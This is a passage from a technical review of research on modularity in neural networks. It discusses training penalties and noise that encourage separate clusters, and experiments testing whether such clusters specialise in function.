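Training can minimize this sum directly, without any noise. For deeper networks, Qian and colleagues add up the same expression over all layers and ignore how the noise spreads to later layers. They call it the weighted-activity penalty. When α = 0, it no longer depends on the activation and becomes an ordinary L2 penalty.

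An example with two signals, a and b, shows why the exponent matters. Two hidden neurons in a linear network must carry the signals to two outputs. Each neuron can carry one signal, with an outgoing weight of 1. Alternatively, one can carry (a + b)/√2 and the other (a − b)/√2, and the outputs recover a and b by adding and subtracting. The squares of each neuron's outgoing weights sum to 1 in both cases.

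With α = 0, the penalty (leaving out σ²) is 2 whether the channels are separate or mixed. With α = 2, it is a² + b² in both cases, so separation again has no advantage. With α = 1, the answer depends on the data. If a is 1 and b is 0, the penalty is 1 for separate channels and 1.41 for mixed ones. If both are 1, it is 2 for separate channels and still 1.41 for mixed ones. Separation therefore helps only if the signals are rarely active together. Accordingly, a linear network with Poisson noise became modular on data in which only one input at a time was non-zero.

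Undoing a mixture adds more to the penalty in a nonlinear network than in a linear one. A ReLU neuron that receives a + b switches on at a point that depends on both signals. If an output should depend only on a, other neurons have to cancel the influence of b, and their activity adds to the penalty. This is probably why α = 2 worked in nonlinear networks but not in linear ones. The table summarizes the tests on the four-function task; the linear network had to reproduce its inputs instead.

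| Pressure | Activation function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, α = 0 | Leaky ReLU | No clear channels |
| Noise, α = 1 or 2 | Leaky ReLU | Four channels |
| Noise, α = 2 | None (linear network) | No clear channels |
| Weighted-activity penalty, α = 2 | ReLU | Four channels |
| Weighted-activity penalty, α = 2 | Sigmoid or tanh | Less modular, especially tanh |
| L2 penalty | ReLU | No clear channels |
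| L1 penalty | ReLU | Very sparse; eigenvalues unstable |
| Penalty on activations alone | ReLU | Modular, but some neurons never activate |
| Dropout, 5 percent | ReLU | Modular |

Sigmoid and tanh level off for large inputs. Once a neuron is on the flat part of the curve, shrinking its incoming weights barely reduces its activation, so the penalty has less effect on those weights.

The dropout result suggests another reason why dropout made perceptrons more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Switching off a neuron changes its output by its activation h. If this happens with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph², which grows with activation in the same way as noise with α = 2. Dropout may therefore favour separate channels as well as near-duplicate neurons. The two effects are hard to tell apart here because neurons in the same channel have nearly the same inputs.

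With the penalty, the network mixed signals only where the task required it, rather than forming four channels in every layer. When two of the inputs had to be combined before the nonlinear functions, the first layer formed three groups and the later layers formed four. When two of the outputs had to be combined instead, the network kept four channels until the last layer.

### Robustness, generalization and data

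Qian and colleagues also trained networks without noise, then tested them with noise. Given enough training data, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty had lower error than those trained with L2, and this advantage appeared together with the four channels. They explain that the contributions of irrelevant inputs normally cancel in an entangled network, but noise disrupts this cancellation.

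The evidence on generalization is less direct, because those experiments used networks that the researchers had built with separate channels. One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both had the same sign. The prebuilt modular networks usually predicted the function equally well when the signs differed, while fully connected ones did much worse. But two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training data just as well. These results show that having the right modules in advance helps generalization, but not that modules produced by the penalty help in the same way.

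Finding the modules also required a number of examples that grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. To learn that an output ignores an input, a network needs examples in which that input changes while the others stay nearly the same, and these become rarer as inputs are added. If learning a function of one input takes about 10 examples, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* estimates that learning four independent functions would take around 40,000, while a learner told in advance which input goes with which output would still need only about 10.

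### Tasks with parts that someone put there

Many networks can solve these tasks equally well, and connection costs and activity-dependent noise both favour those that keep signals separate when they don't need to be combined. A general preference for small weights is not enough, because L2 doesn't distinguish mixed from separate channels and L1 can leave a few connections that still link everything together. A distance cost penalizes longer links more, while a weighted-activity penalty falls more heavily on links from very active neurons. Neither specifies the groups in advance, unlike a penalty on links between predefined clusters.

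But the clearest successes come from tasks that researchers built from independent parts, such as left and right objects or four unrelated functions. In these tasks the correct division is known, the parts need to share little or no information, and the networks have at most a few hundred neurons. In photographs or text, nobody knows the correct division in advance, and most of the useful parts probably share information. Penalizing connections would then either remove some that the network needs or leave most of them in place. The exponential demand for data is another reason for doubt, although it applies to a learner that assumes nothing about its task, and natural data may have more structure that a learner can use. Liu, Gan and Tegmark consider it unclear whether their method works on larger problems.

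## Networks trained with an explicit penalty for links between clusters

Wiring penalties and noise encourage separate parts only indirectly. A more direct approach is to add a clustering measure to the training objective that penalizes strong links between clusters. Networks trained this way will almost inevitably score well on that measure. It is less obvious how much the separation reduces accuracy, and whether the separated clusters do different things.

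### Lowering the eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on which cluster each neuron belongs to. These assignments change in jumps, while gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Filan and colleagues therefore penalized the low eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian instead.

These eigenvalues give a lower bound on the n-cut, but reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller n-cut. The Cheeger inequality provides the guarantee by adding an upper bound. If the second-smallest eigenvalue is λ₂, the graph can be split in two so that at most √(2λ₂) of the edge weight of the side with less volume crosses to the other side. An eigenvalue of 0.02 therefore guarantees a split in which at most 20 percent of that side's weight crosses, and the upper bound approaches zero as the eigenvalue does. The bound is loose for larger eigenvalues.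 In the toy network with two groups, λ₂ is 0.4 and the upper bound is 89 percent, although only 20 percent of the weight crosses. A similar result links the kth eigenvalue to divisions into k clusters.

An eigenvalue also has a simple derivative with respect to each weight, as long as no other eigenvalue equals it. In the toy network, strengthening one link between the groups by 0.01 raises λ₂ by 0.0016, while strengthening one inside a group by the same amount lowers it by 0.0004. The penalty thus weakens links between groups and strengthens links within them. Nobody has to choose the groups in advance, because the penalty acts on whichever divisions are already cleanest. Filan and colleagues kept every hidden neuron at a fixed scale so that training couldn't lower the eigenvalues by rescaling alone.

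The penalty was tested on perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The networks were this small because computing the eigenvalues was slow, mostly because of a coding problem noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The penalty covered the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, with 12 clusters.

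| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Crossing share, trained | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 84% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 74% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 59% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 46% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

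In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60, and slightly more than half of a typical cluster's edge weight now stayed inside it. However, the n-cut of the shuffled copies also fell by 1.12, so about 70 percent of the improvement came from a change in the spread of the weights and the rest from their arrangement. Before pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The 12-cluster score may understate the penalty's effect because the penalized eigenvalues govern divisions into two, three or four parts.

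In the pruned networks, the error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, an increase of more than half on a very easy task, though Filan and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small.

### Starting from clustered weights

The other method takes less computation and changes only the starting weights. Before training, it randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags. It then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. Between hidden layers, this reduces the share of weight connecting neurons with different tags from 90 percent to about 54 percent.

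Perceptrons trained on MNIST from these weights had an n-cut of 8.72 before pruning, compared with 10.07 for their shuffled copies. After pruning, the values were 5.75 and 9.20. On Fashion-MNIST, the pruned networks had an n-cut of 6.27, compared with 9.07 for their shuffled copies. Every network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, and accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of that of ordinary perceptrons.

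The gap of 3.45 on MNIST is more than ten times the gap that pruning produced in perceptrons with ordinary starting weights. But Filan and colleagues assigned the tags at random before training, so the groups could not have reflected any division of the task. Training evidently left much of the initial pattern in place, and pruning sharpened it by removing the weakest links. A network can therefore be far more clusterable than its shuffled copies only because of its starting weights.

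Convolutional networks responded much less. Before pruning, the small ones had slightly lower n-cuts than their copies (10.53 against 10.66 on MNIST), but after pruning they had slightly higher ones (10.15 against 10.00). None of the VGG networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. But Filan and colleagues used a milder factor for these networks, 0.8, which made links within a tag only 3.5 times as strong as the others, compared with almost eight times in the perceptrons. The results therefore don't show that the method is inherently less effective on convolutional networks.

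### Preset clusters and the measure C

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler penalty. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. For one layer's weights, they divide the neurons on the input side and those on the output side into k clusters each, pair the clusters up, and compute

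C = squared weights inside paired clusters ÷ all squared weights

If the k clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights, C is about 1/k. A C of 1 means no links run between clusters.

Golechha and colleagues first measured C in ordinary networks, using a version of spectral clustering adapted to single layers. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. For Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, C was also 0.60 with two clusters, but slightly below chance with four, six or eight.

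These figures are good evidence that the clusters the algorithm found were heavily interlinked, but weaker evidence that no better clusters exist. As published, the algorithm runs k-means separately on the input neurons and the output neurons, and has no step for matching the two sets of clusters. A poor match would lower C even in a layer with clear groups, and could explain the values below chance.

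Squaring also makes C hard to compare with the crossing share. The toy network has a C of 0.94, although 20 percent of its edge weight runs between groups, because squaring shrinks the weak links from 0.25 to 0.0625. The difference grows with more clusters because there are more weak links. Squaring reflects the combined effect of these links fairly well if their signals are unrelated and partly cancel, but C will understate how strongly the clusters interact if the signals tend to rise and fall together.

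The training penalty subtracts a multiple of C from the usual error, so a higher C lowers the total. Unlike the eigenvalue penalty, it requires clusters to be specified from the start. Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from the clusters the algorithm had found brought no lasting advantage. A layer's neurons have no natural order, so any other equal blocks would work as well. C takes much less computation than eigenvalues, which makes the method practical for language models.

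The penalty achieved its immediate aim. After two passes of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), Pythia-70m had these scores:

| Clusters | Chance | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With eight clusters, a network with a C of 0.95 may still have substantial links between clusters. If all links inside clusters had one strength and all links between clusters had another, the links between clusters would make up 39 percent of the total absolute weight.

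A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition reached a C of 1 in every component and still solved the task completely. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, had almost the same frequency pattern as those of an ordinary network, so Golechha and colleagues conclude that it learned the same algorithm. The network's wiring was cleanly separated into clusters, but there was no sign that the clusters performed separate tasks, as with the three branches that Liu and colleagues found in their own modular-addition network.

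### Different, disjoint and smaller circuits

The penalty developed from a 2024 workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*. They reported that clusters in a CIFAR-10 network learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", where a circuit is the part of the network needed for a particular label. Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025, the same month the revised version of the longer paper appeared.

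Golechha and colleagues repeated the claim in the early version of their longer paper. For each of four clusters, they switched off the other three to test whether it was sufficient for recognizing a label, and switched off only that cluster to test whether it was necessary. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. A third handled ships and helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The network was more than 95 percent accurate on every label. Filan and colleagues' much larger VGG networks were less accurate than that on new images, so the figure probably refers to training images.

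These examples don't show that the penalty caused the specialization, because any block of neurons, including one from a network trained without the penalty, will matter more for some labels than for others. The revised version no longer claims that clusters specialize more when training penalizes the links between them.

The language model results also look less like specialization when examined closely. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text, with a penalty on weights in the perceptron inside each layer. They then kept one of four clusters active at a time. According to the main text of the early version, most examples needed only one or two clusters, whereas many needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the penalty. But the appendix explains that these numbers are counts of the clusters that failed when active alone. By that count,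 one cluster typically failed in the penalized model and each of the other three succeeded, so those three were redundant, which is almost the opposite of specialized.

No single cluster was enough for about 30 percent of examples in the ordinary model and about 1 percent in the penalized one. The difference could also mean that the penalized clusters had become less important. GPT-2's attention layers, which pass information between words, remained active throughout and may have been enough for many predictions. Neither test switched off all four clusters at once to check whether the model needed any of them. The revised version added tests on chemistry questions with a clustered version of Gemma, a Google model with about a billion parameters, but these did not restore the claim of specialization.

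The claim that the penalty makes circuits smaller has held up better. For each label, Golechha and colleagues removed weights from the CIFAR-10 network step by step, keeping only those needed for that label. The remaining circuits had on average 61 percent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the penalized one. Part of this difference follows directly from the penalty, because in a fully separated layer with four equal clusters, three-quarters of the weights are already close to zero. A comparison with an equally sparse network without clusters would show how much the clusters themselves contribute.

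The paper also argues that separating a layer into clusters makes its features exponentially easier to search. The number of nearly independent directions a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so four layers a quarter of the size have far fewer in total. This argument holds only if each feature stays within one cluster, which block-shaped weights don't ensure, since a feature can consist of activity in several clusters at once.

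### An independent test

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained convolutional networks with Golechha and colleagues' penalty on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. They divided fully connected layers into four clusters and measured how much information the most active cluster gives about an image's class. With four clusters, this mutual information can range from 0 to 1.39. It was 0.036 in ordinary networks and 0.049 in penalized ones. All four clusters were used regularly, but images of the same class were spread almost evenly across them. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.7 percent.

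They compared the penalty with their own method, which keeps only the most active cluster switched on for each image. Two extra terms in the training objective favour a clear choice for every image and equal use of the clusters. This raised the mutual information to 0.649, with an accuracy of 57.8 percent, about the same as with the penalty. The score is high partly because the extra terms reward a choice of cluster that depends strongly on the image. But training did not assign classes to clusters, and related classes, such as different breeds of dog, still shared a cluster about three times as often as expected by chance. The method does not restrict the weights between clusters.

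Rossigneux and Haroun also assigned each class to the cluster that was most often the most active for it, then removed clusters one at a time. The table compares the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes assigned to the removed cluster and on all other classes. The last column gives the effective number of clusters with assigned classes, which would be 4 if the classes were evenly divided.

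| Training | Hidden layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference | Clusters with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Penalty on links | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 2.5 |
| Penalty on links | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| One active cluster | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
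| One active cluster | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 4.0 |

The difference is above zero even in ordinary networks, because removing the most active block for a class naturally hurts that class more. A positive difference is therefore not enough to show that the penalty makes clusters more specialized. Still, the penalty doubled the difference in both layers, and in the second layer it did better than Rossigneux and Haroun's own method. This is the best evidence that penalizing links can make clusters somewhat more specialized, but it is limited because the results include no measure of variation between training runs and most classes in the penalized networks belonged to just one or two clusters.

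### Penalizing shared information

Links between clusters matter only if they carry information, so researchers can also penalize that information directly. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided the hidden neurons of recurrent networks into two equal groups and penalized the mutual information between them, which is the amount by which knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. Mutual information is zero if the two groups' activities are statistically independent.

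Mutual information between large groups is hard to compute, so a second network was trained to estimate it. This network received the activity of both groups, either from the same moment or from moments shuffled at random, and learned to tell the two cases apart. The better it did this, the more information the groups shared. The second network trained for 20 steps for every step of the main network, which learned its task while reducing the estimate.

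In one task, the network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to output each signal separately. An algorithm that maximizes Q then grouped the neurons into communities based on the correlations between their activities. The normalized agreement between these communities and the two groups was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.02 without the penalty. The penalized network's outputs still accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the original signals.

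Finding the groups in the correlations is a weak test, since the penalty directly suppresses dependence between them. The weights between hidden neurons provide a more independent test, and their Q was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the correlations. For two groups of equal volume, a Q of 0.09 means that 41 percent of the edge weight runs between them, compared with 50 percent for random groups. Without an additional L2 penalty, Q for the weights fell to 0.01, while Q for the correlations stayed at 0.38. Clustering the weights can therefore miss two groups that behave almost independently.

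The other task was to remember two bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. All 20 networks learned it, and on average each group became more closely tied to one bit. But in half of the runs, Q for the weights stayed below 0.1. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues analyse, one group handled both bits and the other had almost no useful connections. The second group's activity was mostly random noise, which shares no information with the first group's activity, so the penalty was low even though the groups had not divided the work.

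In the successful memory runs, the activities separated within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, and the weights followed more slowly. Tomoda and colleagues infer that functional specialization probably drives the change in structure. A penalty that acts on activity, and affects the weights only through it, would also be expected to produce this order.

### Parts that are worth inspecting

Structural modularity may have to be extremely high before it is a good indicator of function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied how sparsely sub-networks were connected and measured how far each one specialized. Specialization rose with separation, but a network with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity. They conclude that designers need either very sparse connections between sub-networks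 or some other way to induce specialization. By this standard, the clusters in Filan and colleagues' pruned perceptrons are far from separate enough, because nearly half of a typical cluster's edge weight still led out of it.

Separation can be useful even if the clusters don't specialize. If almost nothing enters a cluster from outside, an analyst can trace its inputs and outputs while ignoring most of the layer. The smaller circuits on CIFAR-10 suggest that this could save real work, but only in the layers where the penalty applies. In GPT-2, the clusters could still exchange information through the attention layers.

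Separation without specialization is much less useful for removing an unwanted ability. If three clusters can each perform a task, deleting one leaves the ability intact, and if a cluster contributes to many tasks, deleting it damages all of them. In these experiments, specialization was strongest when something besides the link penalty encouraged it. Rossigneux and Haroun made the clusters compete for images, and Tomoda and colleagues used tasks with two independent outputs. Penalizing links seems most promising when combined with this kind of pressure, because the penalty alone doesn't prevent a network from learning the same skill in every cluster.

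## Whether the clusters have functions of their own

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* found no extra specialization even in networks trained to keep their clusters separate. Clusters in ordinary networks are much more strongly linked, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own function. Hod and colleagues tested for this in image classifiers that were not trained to be modular.

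Hod and colleagues started from an ideal case, a network in which every subtask is necessary, exactly one group of neurons performs each subtask, and that group does nothing else. Removing such a group would damage the network's performance, and the group's neurons would all respond to features relevant to the same subtask. Hod and colleagues call these properties importance and coherence. A computer can measure both without a person inspecting the neurons, so the tests work on large networks. But the tests can't show what a group does, and they are presented as a way to choose which groups to study more closely.

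### Comparing clusters with random groups

The team built one graph from weights and another from squared Spearman correlations between activations, and divided each into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. A cluster can span several layers, which tend to represent different things, so the team split every cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. The team also repeated the clustering one layer at a time, using only that layer's links to neighbouring layers.

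For each piece with more than one neuron, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Without this control, a large cluster would seem important just because removing 40 neurons usually does more damage than removing four. They then made four measurements on the real and random groups:

- **Accuracy loss** measures importance. It is the drop in test accuracy after all weights into and out of the group are set to zero.
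- **Class range** measures coherence with respect to labels. It is the largest accuracy loss for any class minus the smallest. If removing a group costs 30 points on cats and 2 on ships, with the other classes in between, the range is 28.
- **Response score** measures coherence with respect to features of any kind. An optimizer adjusts an image to make the group's total activation, ignoring signs, as large as possible. A high total means that a single image can strongly affect the whole group.
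- **Output entropy** is low if the network confidently assigns that image to one class, which suggests that the group serves that class.

Each real group is then ranked from 1 to 20 against its 19 random counterparts. Hod and colleagues convert the rank into a number *p*, which runs from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln *p* over all groups in the network. A group in first place contributes 3.69 and one in last place 0.03. Random ranks give an average of 0.98.

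The effect measure uses sizes instead of ranks. If removing a group costs *x* in accuracy and removing one of its random counterparts costs μ on average, the measure is

effect = average over groups of 2*x* ÷ (*x* + μ)

A group contributes 0 if removing it does not lower the network's performance, 1 if removing it lowers performance as much as removing an average random group, and close to 2 if removing it lowers performance far more.

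The two numbers can disagree because, with the logarithm, a first place raises the Fisher statistic much more than a last place lowers it. If half of the groups came first and half came last, the statistic would be 1.86, almost twice the chance value, even though the typical group would be unremarkable. Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because it means the clustering has found some unusual groups.

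### What removal showed

The table gives results for clusters from whole-network graphs. Figures for the three smaller networks are averages over five training runs, and a dash means no result was published.

| Network and data | Graph | Accuracy loss: Fisher | Accuracy loss: effect | Class range: Fisher | Response score: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
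| | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | – | 1.91 |
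| | Activations | – | – | – | 1.87 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |
| | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – |

Some clusters were more important than random groups. Including the layer-by-layer clusterings, the Fisher statistic for accuracy loss was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 settings after correction for multiple tests. The clearest case was VGG-16, with a statistic of 2.54, the value expected if about 58 percent of the groups ranked above all 19 of their random counterparts and the rest had random ranks. The effect measure of 1.205 means the typical group mattered about 1.5 times as much as a random one.

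The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 has a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an effect measure of only 0.68. Its groups must differ in how much they matter. If they were all alike, an effect measure of 0.68 would mean that each mattered about half as much as a random group, and groups that weak couldn't produce a Fisher statistic of 1.50. For example, if 40 percent of the groups did nearly six times as much damage as random ones and the rest did none, the two numbers would be 1.49 and 0.68, and the average damage would be more than twice that of random groups.

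An effect measure below 1 is weak evidence that clusters matter less than random groups, because even randomly chosen groups would average below 1 if their importance varied. The formula caps each group's contribution at 2, so a few very important groups can't make up for many unimportant ones. If half the groups did no damage when removed and the other half did twice the average damage, the effect measure would be 0.67. The Fisher statistic avoids this problem because it compares every group with the actual spread of random ones.

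### Features without classes

The clusters rarely specialized by class. Only the two weight-based clusterings of the CIFAR-10 VGG had a class range significantly above chance, and output entropy also gave few significant results. In VGG-16, removing a cluster reduced accuracy more than removing a random group did, but the drop varied less between classes. This suggests the important clusters compute something needed to recognize many classes.

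The CIFAR-10 exception is hard to interpret because class range partly measures importance. If removing a group does not hurt performance, its range is about zero, whatever its neurons do, while removing a very important group lets the classes differ more. The same few groups could therefore have produced both of this network's high scores. Dividing the range by the total loss would help separate specialization from importance.

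Coherence was more common when the test did not involve classes. The response score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 settings, but in none of those with small convolutional networks. The differences were usually small. In the ImageNet models, the best image for a cluster affected it roughly 10 to 20 percent more than the best image for a random group affected that group. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, clusters from the activation graph responded about twice as strongly as random groups. This is somewhat expected, because that graph groups neurons whose activations vary together. A high response score is more informative for clusters from the weight graph, which is built without images.

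Weights worked about as well as activations, although Hod and colleagues had thought that weight graphs might do worse because they contain no information about the network in use. For accuracy loss, the Fisher statistic averages 1.66 over the ten weight-based settings and 1.55 over the ten activation-based ones. For the response score, the averages are 1.49 and 1.74, but without the CIFAR-10 VGG both are 1.55. An analyst can apparently find promising clusters from the weights alone, then use data to learn what they do.

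The role of the clusters was easy to see in one case, perceptrons trained to add two digits placed side by side. Hod and colleagues correlated each first-layer neuron with every pixel and averaged the resulting pictures within each cluster. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, more so than random groups of neurons did. The method makes this outcome more likely, since the pixels are also nodes in the graph and neurons strongly linked to the same pixels tend to end up in the same cluster. Still, it couldn't have found such groups if most neurons had relied equally on both halves.

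### Other reasons a cluster might matter

Near-duplicate neurons could make clusters both important and coherent without any interesting division of labour. Duplicates have similar weights and activations, so they tend to share a cluster, and the same images excite them. Removing them together would delete a feature, whereas removing random neurons would usually leave some copies. Lange and colleagues found that dropout encourages such duplicates, and the CIFAR-10 VGGs were trained with dropout.

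Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that duplicates are not the whole explanation. First, activation graphs should be better than weight graphs at finding duplicates, yet in most of the networks their clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. The exception was the CIFAR-10 VGG, where activation graphs had much higher response scores, as one would expect if duplicates mattered there. Second, they trained VGGs without dropout or an L2 penalty and report that many of the scores stayed high. However, the paper gives the same numbers for these networks in its removal results and its image results. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error, so this evidence needs checking.

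Differences in neuron strength are another possible cause. The random groups match each cluster in size and layer, but not in their neurons' total edge weight. Spectral clustering can separate weakly linked remnants from the rest of a network, and removing these would barely affect performance. The strong neurons would then be concentrated in the remaining clusters, and removing those would reduce performance more than average. This could explain the mixture in the CIFAR-10 VGG, since L2 penalties sometimes leave such remnants. Random groups with the same total edge weight would be a better control.

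The importance results also correspond poorly to relative clusterability. Filan and colleagues' small convolutional networks and their unpruned VGGs with dropout and L2 had n-cuts no lower than those of shuffled copies, yet Hod and colleagues found unusually important groups in networks of the same kinds. Béna and Goodman cite these results and *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) as cases in which function emerges without modular structure. Failing the shuffle test is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a network has no functional groups.

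### Groups by input and groups by output

Similar scores for weights and activations do not mean that the two graphs yield the same groups. There is also a difference between what the tests measure, because coherence in the response score depends on what drives the neurons, while importance depends on what the neurons do to the output. This matters because, as Lange and colleagues found, grouping neurons by what drives them and grouping them by their effects give very different results. They studied perceptrons with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using four basic measures of similarity:

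| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across images | Inputs |
| Input sensitivity | small changes to the same pixels affect both | Inputs |
| Output sensitivity | small changes to either shift the ten class scores in the same pattern | Outputs |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the error depends on the activation of the other | Outputs |

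All four measures ignore signs. Each also has a normalized version, which stops a few very active or influential neurons from dominating. Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to give broadly the same groups.

The clusters might not have functions of their own. For example, one neuron may detect a horizontal bar at the top of an image and another a diagonal stroke. Many images contain only one of these features, but both neurons may raise the score for the digit 7, so they would be grouped together by their effect on the output but not by the inputs they respond to. Conversely, two neurons may both detect a closed loop, while one raises the score for 8 and the other the score for 9.

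Training only slightly increased the agreement between the two kinds of grouping. Groupings based on inputs, however, came to agree with one another during training, especially with stronger regularization (dropout or penalties on the weights). A strong L1 penalty also brought moderate agreement between input-based and output-based groupings, but only for output measures without normalization. The number of groups was mostly between two and six in both trained and untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

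These are small networks, and recognizing digits may not have a natural modular solution. Q may also be a poor standard, because its baseline comes from graphs with random links and it is unclear whether that baseline correctly predicts how similar two neurons would be by chance. But if the disagreement also occurs in larger networks, it is a serious problem for inferring function from a single graph. A weight graph adds incoming and outgoing links together, so a cluster may reflect shared inputs, shared outputs or a compromise between them. An analyst who groups neurons by correlated activity may find a set that detects the same thing, but removing that set may damage several unrelated abilities.

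### Two modules with adjustable links

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman built the groups into their networks, instead of looking for them as in the work above, so they could vary the separation and measure its effect on function. Each network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons. Every neuron links to all the others in its own module, and each module has a fraction *p* of the 625 possible links to the other.

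Each module sees one handwritten digit. The network must name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and tell the other module only whether it is odd or even, which takes one bit. The task therefore favours specialization about as much as a task can while still requiring the modules to communicate.

Since the modules are equal in size, Q follows directly from the fraction of links:

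Q = (1 − *p*) ÷ 2(1 + *p*)

| Share of possible links present | Links in each direction | Crossing share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 33% | 208 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 11% | 69 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity. They switched off a module and recorded which digit became harder to read from the whole network. They also checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other varied. In each case they compared a module's score for its own digit with its score for the other one. For example, if the small networks identified each module's own digit 95 percent of the time and the other digit 60 percent of the time, specialization would be 0.39 after correcting for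 guessing. It would be 1 if each module carried full information about its own digit and none about the other.

All three measures stayed low until Q was close to its maximum of 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, which network scientists would call very modular, the modules were only weakly specialized.

This is probably because even a few links can carry far more than the one bit the task requires. At a Q of 0.4, each module of 25 neurons receives 69 links from the other, and nothing in training discourages their use. Extra information about the other digit may also help with the final answer. Test accuracy rose with the number of links. With the fewest links, where the modules specialized most, it was only about 60 percent, slightly above chance.

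Most trained networks are far less separated than this. Inception-V3 had the lowest crossing share of the ImageNet models, at 24 percent, while the two modules specialized strongly only at shares well below 10 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Inception-V3 had 12 clusters and its links have different strengths. But a crossing share of 10 percent doesn't ensure specialization even in a network built for the purpose, so a much higher share is no basis for assuming that clusters have separate functions. Béna and Goodman draw the same conclusion about brains, where researchers often infer function from anatomy.

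### Limited resources and different inputs

How much the modules specialized also depended on the task. When the two digits were often the same, specialization disappeared, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets, so learning to recognize one set helped less with the other. This is a reason to expect clearer functional modules in a system that handles both sound and images than in one that handles only photographs.

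Limiting the size of the modules also encouraged specialization. When each module saw only its own digit, specialization depended most on the number of links between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, it depended more on module size, and the modules began to specialize when one became too small to recognize both digits by itself.

The modules also specialized more when they fed into a shared output than when each had its own output and the network used the more confident one. With separate outputs, a single module often made most of the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that making decisions and supplying context could count as different functions, which their measures would miss. A low score on such a measure may mean only that the researchers tested for the wrong division of labour.

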